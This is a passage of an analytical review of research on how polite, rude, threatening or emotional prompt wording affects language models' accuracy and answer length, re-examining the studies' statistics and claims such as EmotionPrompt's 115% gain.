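Kumar and Dobariya were mainly interested in output length. Companies that sell access to language models charge by the token, often a short word or part of one, so longer answers cost more. Average length varied much more with tone than accuracy did. The tone that produced the shortest answers used 13.1% fewer tokens than the tone that produced the longest for GPT-5-nano, about 23% fewer for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 44.3% fewer for Flash Lite, which averaged 2,195 tokens with the polite prompt and 1,222 with the neutral one.

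Requests for short or quick answers in some of the prefixes are a simpler possible explanation than tone. The rude prefix includes "Do not waste my time or give any extra text", and the very rude one asks for an answer "without any useless commentary". The neutral prefix asks for a single letter, and the threatening one for an instant answer. The sycophantic, very polite and polite prefixes make no such request, and they produced the longest answers from three of the four models. A polite request for a short reply might have had the same effect, but the pair did not test one.

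Their length averages also depend on a few very long replies. Flash Lite used 10,358 tokens on the cannon question with the neutral prompt and 435 with the rude one. That reply alone adds 18 tokens to the neutral average over 570 questions. Medians would have shown whether tone affects the typical answer.

An experiment that avoided the brevity problem found a smaller effect in the opposite direction. In *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption*, Alavi, Nozari and Luangrath (2025) took real requests that people had sent to ChatGPT and had GPT-4-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, make the plain ones polite and the polite ones plain. For example, "Write a critique of the Hundred cricket format" became "Could you please write a critique of the Hundred cricket format?" They kept the 15,961 pairs whose lengths differed by at most five tokens. GPT-4-Turbo's answers averaged nearly 500 tokens, and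 its answers to the polite versions were about 14 tokens shorter after adjusting for the length of the request. In a separate check, 401 people rated the answers to 20 pairs of prompts about equally good.

In Kumar and Dobariya's data, GPT-4o wrote 277 tokens on average with the polite prompt, 270 with the neutral one and 223 with the rude one. The two studies do not strictly contradict each other, since they used different models and tasks, and most of Alavi and colleagues' "non-polite" requests were ordinary commands without any insult. Alavi and colleagues' evidence is better suited to questions about everyday politeness, because it covers thousands of phrasings instead of one per tone. A 3% saving is also much smaller than 44%. Developers who want shorter answers have more direct means than rudeness. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) describes a verbosity setting, which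 explicit instructions about length override.

### Does tone switch a model into another mode?

In the May paper, Dobariya and Kumar conjecture that tone affects each model differently because a routing mechanism inside the model detects the emotional charge of a prompt and selects one of several reasoning modes. Rude prompts might trigger a slow mode with a long chain of hidden reasoning, while neutral prompts might trigger a fast mode that skips it. Flattery might push the model towards agreeing with the user, and threats might divert effort into safety checks. They describe these modes as "speculative at this point" and plan to test the idea.

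Their only direct evidence is that Flash Lite's response times varied by as much as 40% between tones in initial testing. Response times also depend on how busy the provider's servers are and how long the prompt is. Flash Lite also fits the theory poorly. Google's developer guide, *Gemini thinking*, lists it as a model that does not use hidden reasoning, which Google calls "thinking", unless the developer turns it on. The May paper mentions only default settings. If that covers thinking, the model with the widest swings had no slow mode to switch to.

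The pair also cite the fact that Gemini 2.5 models are mixtures of experts, in which a learned router sends each token through only some of the parameters. This saves computation, but the router does not control whether the model reasons for longer, so its existence is no evidence for reasoning modes.

The word "routing" can be misleading for GPT-5-nano, because OpenAI's router for GPT-5 is in the ChatGPT app, where it sends each message to a fast model or a reasoning model. Dobariya and Kumar used the programming interface, which gives developers the reasoning model alone. Tone might influence the app's router, but these experiments could not have detected that.

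These objections leave open a weaker version of the conjecture, that tone affects how long a reasoning model reasons on a given prompt. Google's *Start building with Gemini 2.5 Flash* explains that this model adjusts how much it thinks based on "the perceived task complexity", and a threat could conceivably make a question look harder. The July results for Gemini 2.5 Flash fit this explanation. Its advantage under threat vanished when the team switched thinking off, but the prefixes and answer format changed at the same time.

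GPT-5-nano fits less well. Its hidden reasoning stayed on in July, and OpenAI counts hidden reasoning tokens as output. The model used 1,234 tokens with the threat, 1.5% more than the 1,216 it used with the neutral prompt, and the 11-point loss did not recur. Flash Lite's results don't support the idea that more reasoning explains better scores, since its answers were both shortest and most accurate with the neutral prompt.

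The conjecture's greater weakness is that it can explain any result. When threats helped Gemini 2.5 Flash, the pair inferred that pressure had triggered deep reasoning. When threats hurt GPT-5-nano, they inferred that pressure had triggered safety checks. When GPT-4o barely reacted, they inferred that it treats emotion as irrelevant. They came up with each explanation after seeing the scores. To be testable, the theory would have to predict which tone helps a model before anyone tests that model.

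Much of this is easy to check, because Google reports the number of thinking tokens for every request. A researcher could ask Gemini 2.5 Flash the same questions in all seven tones with thinking on, see whether threats lengthen the thinking, and then repeat the test with thinking off and nothing else changed. If tone works by changing the amount of reasoning, the accuracy differences should shrink or disappear with thinking off. With thinking on, they should be largest on the questions where the thinking grew most. OpenAI lets developers set GPT-5-nano's reasoning effort, which allows a similar test, and turning thinking on in Flash Lite could test the reverse.

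Cai and colleagues recommend testing tone on open models, whose training data and routing mechanisms are public. Roughly this kind of experiment has been done for decisions, but not for correct answers. *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* (2026) compared the open model Qwen3 with and without its thinking mode. Emotional manipulation shifted the model's choices more when thinking was on, and the shift grew with the length of the reasoning. If the same held for benchmark questions, longer reasoning would make a model more sensitive to tone, but the July tests, which used step-by-step answers, mostly showed smaller effects. The link between length and sensitivity is only a correlation, and close choices may both take longer to reason through and be easier to shift.

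## Politeness tests on larger question sets and in other languages

The 50-question result attracted attention partly because an earlier, far larger study had pointed to the opposite conclusion. In *Should We Respect LLMs?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024) wrote eight versions of the same request, from very polite to insulting, in English, Chinese and Japanese. They tested the prompts on 5,700 MMLU questions, 5,200 questions from the Chinese benchmark C-Eval, and 5,591 from a Japanese version of MMLU that they built. They ran GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in all three languages, plus one other model per language (Meta's Llama 2 70B for English).

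### Eight levels of politeness

Native speakers' rankings of the prompts matched the intended order. The table gives the English scores in per cent. The last column is for Llama 2 before it was trained as a chat assistant.

| Level | How the prompt begins | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 chat | Llama 2 base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (politest) | "Could you please answer" | 60.0 | 75.8 | 55.1 | 54.7 |
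| 7 | "Could you please answer" | 58.3 | 78.7 | 55.3 | 54.8 |
| 6 | "Can you please answer" | 58.0 | 78.6 | 52.2 | 54.8 |
| 5 | "Please answer" | 58.1 | 78.2 | 50.8 | 53.7 |
| 4 | "Answer the question" | 57.9 | 79.1 | 51.7 | 52.3 |
| 3 | "You are required to answer" | 59.4 | 73.9 | 49.0 | 53.5 |
| 2 | "You answer the question" | 57.1 | 76.6 | 51.3 | 54.1 |
| 1 (rudest) | "Answer these question you scum bag!" | 51.9 | 76.5 | 28.4 | 51.2 |

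Llama 2's chat version scored 23 points lower with the insult than with the next level up, and GPT-3.5 scored about 5 points lower. GPT-4's scores follow no trend. It scored lowest with the stiff command at level 3, and slightly higher with the insult than with the politest prompt. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), presents the 50-question study as a direct counterpoint to this one, but for GPT-4 the two studies' results for the rudest and politest prompts hardly conflict. The evidence against rudeness comes mainly from the two weaker models.

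Some of the loss in those models came from refusals. Llama 2 sometimes replied to the insulting prompt that it could not answer questions containing threats or derogatory terms, and GPT-3.5 also declined at times. Yin and colleagues marked a reply correct if the right option appeared anywhere in it, so a plain refusal counted as wrong. A model that refused half the questions and answered the rest as usual would score about 27%, close to Llama 2's 28.4%. Yin and colleagues give examples of refusals but not how many there were, so it is unknown how much of the loss came from refusals and how much from worse reasoning.

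The base model's results support this reading. Its score fell only 3.5 points between the politest and rudest prompts, while the chat version's fell 26.7. The chat version had further training, in which people's examples and ratings teach a model how to behave in conversation. Such training commonly also teaches a model to reject abuse.

GPT-4's dip at level 3 is harder to attribute to politeness. It scored 5.2 points lower there than at level 4, a gap of about 300 questions. Even if the change of prompt had altered the result on a fifth of the questions, the gap would be about nine standard errors, so the two prompts almost certainly performed differently. But GPT-4 did better with the two ruder prompts, and GPT-3.5 got its second-best score at level 3. The level 3 prompt also contains the odd phrase "You must follow the order", which could mean obeying a command or keeping to a sequence.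 Because each level had only one phrasing, we can't tell whether the tone or that phrase lowered GPT-4's score.

The levels also differ in their instructions. The politest prompt says the model doesn't have to give reasons, while level 4 forbids them. A model allowed to give reasons might work through the question before answering, and GPT-3.5 did best with the politest prompt. Kumar and Dobariya's July test had the same problem.

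In Chinese, GPT-4's scores stayed within 0.9 points across all eight politeness levels. GPT-3.5 scored about 2.5 points lower with the most deferential Chinese prompt than with the middle levels, and lowest with the insult. In Japanese, GPT-3.5 scored highest at level 2, a blunt command (52.0%), and lowest with the insult (44.8%). Yin and colleagues attribute the differences between languages to culture. They may be right, but any eight sentences will rank differently across nine combinations of language and model, even if culture plays no part.

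They tested significance with paired t-tests in which each subject, such as anatomy or philosophy, was one data point. This is much closer to a question-level test than a run-level one, because it shows whether the gap recurs across different material. But eight politeness levels make 28 pairs, which comes to 252 comparisons across nine combinations of language and model. About 13 of those would be significant by chance if wording had no effect, and the paper applies no correction.

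Refusals distorted another of their measures in the opposite direction. The team tested for stereotypes by asking models to rate pairs of sentences that differed only in a word such as "old" or "young", then counting the pairs that received different ratings. With the English insult, GPT-3.5 often refused to rate either sentence. The measure counted these double refusals as equal treatment, so the model looked less biased because it had refused to answer.

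### Three later models and six subjects

In December 2025, Cai and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Meta's Llama 4 Scout on 1,446 questions from six MMLU subjects. Three subjects were in science (anatomy, astronomy and college biology) and three in the humanities (American history, philosophy and professional law). The very polite and very rude prefixes came from the 50-question study.

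Very rude prompts scored lower than neutral or very polite ones in 27 of 36 comparisons, higher in five, and the same in four. This is weaker evidence than 36 independent comparisons would provide, because each very rude score appears twice, once against neutral and once against very polite, and all three models answered the same questions. The pattern was weaker for Gemini, where very rude prompts scored lower in seven comparisons, higher in three, and the same in two.

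Most individual results were too uncertain to interpret. Three models, six subjects and three pairs of tones give 54 comparisons, four of which were significant at the 5% level. If tone had no effect, an average of 2.7 would be significant by chance, and there would be four or more about 28% of the time if the tests were independent. Grouping the subjects into science and humanities gives another 18 comparisons, of which three were significant and 0.9 would be expected by chance. The p-values below follow from the published intervals.

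| Questions | Model | Comparison | Difference (points) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy | GPT-4o mini | Neutral minus very rude | +3.1 | 0.008 |
| Philosophy | GPT-4o mini | Very polite minus neutral | −2.1 | 0.010 |
| Philosophy | Llama 4 Scout | Neutral minus very rude | +3.2 | 0.007 |
| Professional law | Llama 4 Scout | Neutral minus very rude | +1.9 | 0.043 |
| All science | GPT-4o mini | Very polite minus very rude | +1.4 | 0.036 |
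| All humanities | Llama 4 Scout | Very polite minus very rude | +1.4 | 0.013 |
| All humanities | Llama 4 Scout | Neutral minus very rude | +1.9 | 0.0016 |

In the first two rows, GPT-4o mini did worse on philosophy questions with either the polite or the rude prefix than with none, so the drop may come from adding any extra sentence rather than from rudeness.

Cai and colleagues' figures fit poorly with their conclusion that significant effects appear only in the humanities and largely fade when subjects are combined. One of the three significant combined results is in science, and the share of significant comparisons rises from 7% to 17% when subjects are combined, as one would expect if a small, steady effect is tested on more questions.

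The paper also contains numerical errors. Its intervals are given as the mean plus or minus a margin, so each should be centred on its mean, but five of the 72 clearly are not. For GPT-4o mini on anatomy, the paper reports that the very polite prompt led the very rude one by 1.23 points, with an interval from −1.33 to 5.28, which is centred on 1.98. The reported mean is wrong, because neutral led very rude by 1.73 and very polite led neutral by 0.25, which add up to 1.98. For Llama on anatomy, the reported lead is 1.73, but the same check gives 0.25. The other three cases are mostly sign errors. All five intervals include zero, so the errors do not change any conclusion about significance.

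The published law results don't match the ten runs that the paper describes. Ten runs of 500 questions produce 5,000 answers per tone, so any difference in accuracy must be a multiple of 0.02 percentage points. Seven of the nine differences, including 0.67 and 1.93, are not multiples of 0.02. All nine match values that three runs could produce, so the analysis may have used three runs instead of ten. The intervals would still be valid, because they are calculated from the spread between questions, which already includes the extra noise of fewer runs.

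### Correcting for many comparisons

The simplest correction for running many tests, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. The Holm method multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first result that is not significant. Both limit the chance of even one false positive to the same level, and Holm never finds fewer effects than Bonferroni. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient because it limits only the expected share of false positives among the results called significant.

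None of the four significant results for single subjects remains significant after any of these corrections. The smallest p-value, 0.007, becomes about 0.4 when multiplied by 54. The result for Llama on the humanities remains significant if the correction counts only the 18 combined comparisons (0.0016 × 18 = 0.03), but not if it counts all 72 (0.0016 × 72 = 0.12). No rule fixes the size of a family, the set of tests that share a correction, so researchers have to choose it.

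Cai and colleagues did not adjust for multiple testing because their comparisons were "predefined and limited in number". Planning comparisons in advance guards against p-hacking, but it does not make any of the 72 tests less likely to reach significance by chance.

Correction has a cost too. On the 311 philosophy questions, a gap would have had to reach about 3.9 points to survive a correction for 54 tests, and few tone effects on ordinary questions are that large. A failure to survive is therefore weak evidence that tone does nothing. It is better to ask fewer questions of more data. Weighting the published science and humanities results by their number of questions gives one comparison per model over all 1,446 questions, neutral minus very rude:

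- GPT-4o mini: +1.2 points (95% interval 0.2 to 2.2, p about 0.02)
- Llama 4 Scout: +1.6 points (0.6 to 2.6, p about 0.002)
- Gemini 2.0 Flash: −0.1 points (−1.0 to 0.9)

With three tests, the first two results pass the Holm correction. If the family also includes the very polite minus very rude comparison for each model, there are six tests and only Llama's result passes. The analysis was also chosen after seeing the data, so it is less trustworthy than a planned one. Still, the best estimate is that this insult lowered the scores of two of the three models by between one and two points. The team tried only one insult, so it is unknown whether others would have the same effect.

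### "Please" against "I order you"

In *Prompting Science Report 1*, from the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) used fewer questions and many more repeats. They gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, which are multiple-choice problems in biology, physics and chemistry that are hard even for people with doctorates. One version of the prompt began "Please answer the following question" and another "I order you to answer the following question". They put each question to each model 100 times per version, and the answers varied even with the temperature set to 0.

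Accuracy on individual questions varied a great deal with the wording. GPT-4o's accuracy was 61 points higher with "please" on one question and 63 points higher with "I order you" on another. The report lists the ten largest gaps in each direction. Those twenty questions moved the average by only 0.4 points, in favour of the command, because the gains and losses nearly cancelled.

The listed gaps have very small p-values, but the p-values are uncorrected, and Meincke and colleagues chose these gaps because they were the largest. A fair correction counts all 198 questions, since any of them could have made the list. Seventeen of the twenty gaps would still pass a Bonferroni correction, so random variation between answers cannot explain most of them. The measured gaps are probably larger than the true ones, though, since a question reaches the top ten partly because its true gap is large and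 partly because random variation widened the measured gap.

How much to discount them depends on how widely the true gaps vary from question to question. Suppose the true gaps have a standard deviation of 12 points around zero, and chance between answers adds noise with a standard deviation of 6. If both follow a bell curve, the best guess for the true gap is

measured gap × 12² / (12² + 6²),

or 80% of it. A gap that measures 40 points would then come out at about 32 when someone asked the question another 100 times. Picking new data for the chosen questions would remove the bias without any assumptions.

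The team also did not run the "please" version twice as a control, which would have shown how many questions move by 30 points with no change of wording. Answers at temperature 0 vary for technical reasons, such as how a provider's computers group requests, and those may differ between batches of runs. The formula for the p-values does not account for this drift because it assumes that all 200 answers to a question are independent.

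Even if every listed gap is real, it can't help a person choose a tone, because nothing in the questions shows beforehand which ones "please" will affect. Either tone would help on some questions and hurt on others. The gaps also make small average effects hard to detect. The twenty listed questions alone give the per-question difference a standard deviation of about 12 points. With 198 questions, the standard error of the average is at least 0.85 points, so the test could reliably detect only effects of about 2.4 points or more, however many times the team repeated it.

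### How the pass mark changes the score

Meincke and colleagues graded each question pass or fail instead of averaging its 100 answers. They used three pass marks, which required at least 51, at least 90, or all 100 answers to be right. With the benchmark's standard prompt, GPT-4o's pass rate was 17.7 percentage points lower at the strictest mark than at the loosest, and GPT-4o mini's was 10.6 points lower.

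The right pass mark depends on the use. Someone who asks once and cannot tolerate an error cares about the strictest mark, while someone who asks many times and takes the most common answer can accept 51%. The pass mark also determines which effects of wording are counted. A question that goes from 49 right answers to 52 changes from fail to pass at the loosest mark, but one that goes from 55 to 89 does not change its result at any of the three marks.

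The table shows the share of questions passed with "I order you" minus the share passed with "please", in points.

| Pass mark | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 51 of 100 right | +4.0 (p = 0.065) | −6.6 (p = 0.006) |
| 90 of 100 right | +3.5 (p = 0.078) | +0.5 (p = 0.809) |
| 100 of 100 right | 0.0 (p = 1.000) | +1.5 (p = 0.316) |

At the loosest mark, the command raised GPT-4o's accuracy and lowered GPT-4o mini's. A researcher who tested only GPT-4o mini and reported only that mark could have claimed that politeness improves accuracy by nearly seven points. That result remains significant after correcting for the six tests in the table (0.006 × 6 = 0.036), but not after correcting for all 36 comparisons between prompts in the report, and it disappears at the other two marks.

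Meincke and colleagues also say that at the strictest mark neither model did significantly better than random guessing, which they put at 25%. That comparison is harsh, because a guesser who picks afresh each time has practically no chance of getting even 51 of 100 attempts at a question right, let alone all of them. A guesser would pass a quarter of the questions only by picking one letter for each question and repeating it every time.

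### Rated quality in English, Hindi and Spanish

In *No Universal Courtesy*, Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026) report that politeness improves answers by up to 11%. They released PLUM, a collection of 1,500 prompts, with 500 each in English, Hindi and Spanish. Equal numbers of prompts are friendly, deferential, blunt or challenging, condescending, or bare commands such as "Explain quantum entanglement." Five models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, answered each prompt three times, once with no earlier conversation, once after a polite one and once after a rude one, for 22,500 answers in all.

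The 11% gain is in the team's score for each answer, not in accuracy. The score is the average of eight automatic measures, including grammar, readability, toxicity and how smoothly one sentence follows another. None of them tests whether the answer is true, so a fluent wrong answer could score higher than a clumsy correct one.

The figure also measures the effect of the earlier conversation's tone, not the prompt's. Llama 3 scored 0.639 out of 1 in English after a polite conversation and 0.578 after a rude one, a relative gain of 10.6%. Averaged over the five models, the gain was 0.030, or about 5%. The tone of the English prompt itself had no significant effect (p = 0.21), and friendly prompts worked best for only one of the five models.

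Part of the gain may come from how one of the eight measures works. It compares the meaning of the answer with that of the user's earlier questions by turning both into lists of numbers and measuring how closely they align. The same answer about economics will probably score higher after a polite question than after one padded with insults. Mehta and colleagues report that rude conversations scored lower mainly on this measure and the one for grammar.

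In Spanish the tone of the prompt did matter, but in the other direction, with blunt, challenging prompts scoring 0.068 higher than friendly ones (p = 0.001). In Hindi neither the prompt nor the earlier conversation made a significant difference. Of the main effects in the three languages, only the Spanish one would remain significant after correction for all the tests the team ran on tone and history. The team also predicted that answers would be best after a polite conversation, second best with no earlier conversation, and worst after a rude one. They mark this prediction as supported, but in their table that order holds for three of the fifteen combinations of model and language, all in English.

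### Newer models and several phrasings per tone

All of these tests used models released in 2025 or earlier. One of the newest studies, from September 2026, covers a different task. In *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?*, Zhang and Li (2026) asked eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, to rate how relevant a passage is to a search query on a scale from 0 to 3. The set held 3,498 query-passage pairs that people had already rated, though the three flagship models rated only 40% of them. The rating instructions stayed the same word for word, and only the sentences around them changed, from rude to deferential in five steps.

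They measured agreement with the human ratings by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Switching from the neutral wording to the rudest or most deferential one changed kappa by at most 0.023 for six of the eight models. GPT-5.5's kappa changed by less than 0.01 in either direction.

The two exceptions both came from DeepSeek V4 Flash, which agreed better with people, by about 0.05, at both the rude and deferential extremes. With neutral wording it had been more generous than the human raters, and both extremes made it stricter, which brought its ratings closer to theirs. Zhang and Li argue that this is a shift in leniency rather than better judgement, because the same change would look like an improvement against strict raters and a decline against lenient ones. They suggest that such shifts could also reconcile the earlier findings about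 rudeness. This could apply to ratings, but a multiple-choice question has no scale on which a model can be lenient, so it does not obviously explain the accuracy results of Yin and colleagues or the 50-question study.

Gemini 3.5 Flash seemed to do worse with deferential wording. Zhang and Li wrote three paraphrases for each tone, and only one of the deferential ones caused the drop, lowering kappa from 0.45 to 0.27. An automatic politeness classifier had scored all three the same. Most earlier teams wrote only one prompt per tone. If Zhang and Li had done the same and happened to write the paraphrase that caused the drop, they would have reported that excessive courtesy badly damages the model's judgement.

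For Gemini 3.1 Pro, which reasons before it answers, rude prompts more than doubled the length of the hidden reasoning compared with neutral ones, and produced the lowest agreement. Tone can apparently change how long a model thinks, as Dobariya and Kumar conjectured, but here the extra thinking didn't help. The rude wording also told the model not to waste time on explanations, so Zhang and Li could not fully separate the effect of rudeness from that of the request for brevity. Separating them requires varying the two independently, which Bennett (2026) set out to do with six models for the software company Arize AI in *Does being rude to AI work?*

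## Emotional appeals and the 115% improvement claim

Most of the politeness studies found differences of a few percentage points. In *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) reported a much larger effect from emotional appeals, which tell a model that the answer matters to someone or urge it to do well. Adding such sentences, a technique they called EmotionPrompt, reportedly improved performance on one benchmark by 115%. That figure is a relative gain on a very low score, and it counts only the best of eleven sentences.

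### Eleven sentences and 45 tasks

The team drew on psychological theories of motivation to write eleven short additions to prompts, and put them one at a time after an ordinary instruction. The best known is "This is very important to my career." Others include "You'd better be sure" and "Take pride in your work and give it your best." They tested six models: ChatGPT, GPT-4, Llama 2, Vicuna, BLOOM and Flan-T5-Large.

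Of the 45 tasks, 24 came from Instruction Induction, a set of fairly simple tasks such as making a word plural. The other 21 came from BIG-Bench, a collection of tasks that were too hard for most models at the time. Li and colleagues measured accuracy on Instruction Induction and a normalised score on BIG-Bench, where 0 is random guessing and 100 is human expert performance. They ran both sets with human-written instructions and again with instructions from APE, a program that uses a language model to write them.

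They reported a relative improvement of 8.00% on Instruction Induction and 115% on BIG-Bench, and described the improvement as consistent across all six models.

They also asked 106 people, nine in ten of them students, to rate GPT-4's answers to 30 questions. GPT-4 answered each question once with a plain prompt and once with an emotional one. The raters scored each answer from 1 to 5 for quality, truthfulness and responsibility, and answers to the emotional prompts scored 10.9% higher on average. Yarkoni's objection to the single-video experiment applies here too. Having 106 raters helps to measure how good those 60 answers were, but it doesn't show whether emotional prompts would improve GPT-4's answers to other questions, or even to the same questions on a second attempt.

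To explain the effect, Li and colleagues calculated how much each word of the prompt contributed to the output of Flan-T5-Large, their smallest model. Positive words such as "confidence" and "success" contributed more than half of the total on four of eight tasks. This is evidence that the words influenced the output, but not that they improved it. On BIG-Bench, adding the emotional sentences to human-written instructions lowered Flan-T5-Large's average score from 4.66 to 2.63.

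### How a small gain becomes 115%

Relative gains grow very large when the starting score is close to zero. Take an invented test of 400 questions with four options each, on which an expert would get everything right. Guessing gives 25%, so the normalised score is

(accuracy − 25) / 75 × 100.

A weak model answers 106 of 400 questions correctly, or 26.5%, which is a normalised score of 2. With an emotional sentence in the prompt, it answers nine more correctly and its score rises to 5, a relative gain of 150%. A stronger model that goes from 220 correct answers to 229 also gains nine, but its score rises from 40 to 43, a relative gain of 7.5%. The average of the two relative gains is 79%, which is far from the gain of either model.

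The BIG-Bench results follow this pattern. With instructions written by people, adding an emotional sentence raised Llama 2's score from 0.06 to an average of 1.56, a gain of 1.5 points or 2,500%. GPT-4 went from 22.69 to 23.87, a gain of 1.2 points or 5%. With APE's instructions, Llama 2 started at −0.16, and dividing by a negative score turns an improvement into a negative percentage.

Li and colleagues avoided such absurd results by averaging over the six models before calculating the relative improvement, but the averages were low too. Readers can recalculate the 115% figure from the published scores.

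| Who wrote the instructions | No added sentence | Average of the eleven | Best of the eleven | Relative gain (average) | Relative gain (best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10.16 | 10.61 | 11.92 | 4.4% | 17.3% |
| APE | 2.39 | 5.20 | 7.47 | 118% | 213% |

The mean of 17.3% and 213% is 115%. The same method gives the 8.00% for Instruction Induction.

Vaugrante and colleagues objected that Li and colleagues had cherry-picked the best sentence. When Vaugrante's group averaged over all eleven sentences, the gain was 4.42% on BIG-Bench and 2.58% across all the benchmarks. Both figures match the results for human-written instructions and exclude the APE results. The 2.58% also appears to come from adding accuracies and normalised scores, which are on different scales.

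Choosing the best sentence roughly quadrupled the gain for instructions written by people, so the objection is a good one, but that choice explains only part of the 115%. For APE's instructions, the average gain across all eleven sentences is still 118%. Averaging that with the gain for human-written instructions, as Li and colleagues did, would give about 61%. Most of the 115% comes from APE's instructions and their baseline score of 2.39.

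That row is a poor reason to use emotional prompts. GPT-4 scored 22.69 with the instructions written by people and only 6.70 with APE's. Adding emotional sentences raised the APE score to 14.67 on average. This may well be a real effect, since the average doesn't depend on picking the best-scoring sentence, but it closed only about half the gap. GPT-4 still did better with the human-written instructions and no emotional sentence.

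### What picking the best of eleven does

If none of the eleven sentences had any effect, their scores would still differ by chance, and reporting only the best score would make one sentence look helpful by luck. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest score will be on average 1.59 standard errors above the mean of all eleven. On a task where each score has a standard error of 2 points, the top-scoring sentence would look about 3 points better than average despite having no effect.

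Averaging over models does not remove this bias if the researcher first picks a winner for each model, as Li and colleagues did, because every winner's score is too high. Averaging over many tasks before picking does reduce the bias. With 21 such tasks, the standard error of the average falls to 2/√21, or 0.44 points, and the winner's advantage falls to about 0.7 points.

Significance tests have the same problem. The calculation that gave about 40% for ten tone prefixes gives a 43% chance of at least one false positive in eleven independent tests. That includes sentences that seem to do harm, and the chance that at least one seems to help is about 24%. In practice the researcher compares all eleven sentences with one baseline, so a baseline that is low by chance makes all of them look good. If the baseline is as noisy as each of the other scores, the 43% falls to about 30%, but the false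 positives tend to occur together, which can look like confirmation.

The usual remedy is to pick the best prompt on one set of questions and measure its gain on another. Li and colleagues' results allow a rough version of this check. The career sentence was the best of the eleven on Instruction Induction but did poorly on BIG-Bench. They concluded that different tasks need different emotional sentences. But chance would also produce different best sentences on different benchmarks, and their data can't distinguish the two explanations.

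The winning prompt on BIG-Bench mentions the user's career, but it also asks the model for a confidence score and a brief explanation of its main reasons. Asking for reasons can change accuracy on its own, so the gain may not come from the emotional appeal. The first of the eleven sentences has no emotional content and only asks for a confidence score.

Li and colleagues also tested three models on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. They reported average improvements of 19% in truthfulness and 12% in informativeness (how often an answer tells the reader anything). These are percentage-point differences, calculated using the best sentence for each model and measure separately. For ChatGPT, the sentence that raised informativeness most (from 53% to 94%) lowered truthfulness from 75% to 61%, so no single prompt produced both improvements.

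Averaged over all eleven sentences and all three models, truthfulness rose by about 3 points and informativeness fell by about 5. Vicuna's informativeness fell most. With the sentence that asked whether that was its final answer, Vicuna's replies were 100% truthful and 0% informative, which are scores a model can get by never committing to anything.

### Later tests of the claim

Vaugrante and colleagues also tested EmotionPrompt on new questions, as part of a wider replication of prompting techniques. They added one of its sentences at random to each question, leaving out "Are you sure?" because models tended to reply to it and ignore the task. Overall accuracy rose by 1%, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.74). The largest gain for any model on any benchmark, 8.7 points for Meta's small Llama 3 8B, was not significant either (p = 0.16).

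Choosing a sentence at random measures the average effect, so the fair comparison is with the recalculated 4.42%, not the 115%. By that comparison, the two studies roughly agree. With human-written instructions, Li and colleagues' eleven sentences raised average accuracy on Instruction Induction by only 0.33 points, and three of the six models, including GPT-4, did worse with them. The replication's results don't rule out an equally small gain.

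*The Good, The Bad, and Why* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023), the original team's follow-up, again presents EmotionPrompt as a way to enhance performance and adds "EmotionAttack" as a way to impair it. It came out before the recalculation, so it does not address the criticism.

In *Sticks and Stones*, Joshi, Sharma and colleagues ran a much larger test on five leading models from 2026. They wrote down four hypotheses in advance and ran 28,000 trials on four reasoning benchmarks, comparing positive and negative emotional framings at three strengths with a neutral prompt. One theory was that praise would lower accuracy by making a model too agreeable, and another was that threats would lower it as stress does in people.

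Positive and negative framings differed by 0.04 points (95% interval −0.34 to +0.42). Both scored 1.3 to 1.4 points below the neutral prompts, which had 88.9% accuracy. That loss was significant before the Holm correction (p about 0.02) but not after it (p about 0.06). The team later added a control with an irrelevant, unemotional sentence, and its results also suggested that extra text is mildly distracting. They treat this control as exploratory because they thought of it after seeing the main result.

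Joshi and colleagues conclude that the originally claimed improvement of 8% to 115% does not hold up in a properly sized test. They provide strong evidence that emotional appeals do not usefully improve the accuracy of current models. But a model that already scores 88.9% couldn't improve by 115% under any prompt, so their test provides little evidence about weak models with poor instructions, which is where the 115% figure came from. They also put the original sample at 13 to 20 items, whereas Li and colleagues list 100 questions for most tasks and 15 to 25 for only a few.

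### Six emotions on six benchmarks

*Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, April 2026) tests whether the user's emotions affect model performance. Li and colleagues had encouraged the model or told it about the stakes, but this team added a sentence in which the user expresses happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise. GPT-4o wrote a new sentence of five to eight words for each question, such as "I'm seriously freaking out about this decision!" Using thousands of sentences makes the results less dependent on particular wording than in studies that use one phrasing per tone.

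They gave the questions to three open models, Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.2, with randomness set to its minimum. The six benchmarks covered school mathematics (GSM8K), medical exams (MedQA), reading comprehension (BoolQ), elementary science and common sense (OpenBookQA), social situations (SocialIQA) and assorted hard reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard).

Most changes were close to zero. The table shows the smallest and largest effects of the six emotions on GSM8K, in percentage points. It includes a fourth model, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS, which the team added for this benchmark.

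| Model | Accuracy with no emotion | Worst emotion | Best emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 94.97% | −0.35 (surprise) | +0.45 (sadness) |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 95.00% | −0.38 (anger) | +0.12 (happiness) |
| Qwen3-14B | 93.93% | −0.19 (surprise) | +0.22 (happiness) |
| GPT-OSS | 94.67% | −1.80 (anger) | +0.23 (happiness) |

DeepSeek's gain of 0.45 percentage points on GSM8K, from the best of six emotions, amounts to about six of the 1,319 test questions. All four models already scored about 94% or 95%, so a ceiling effect limits the improvement this benchmark can show. Moving the emotional sentence to the middle or the end of the question made little difference.

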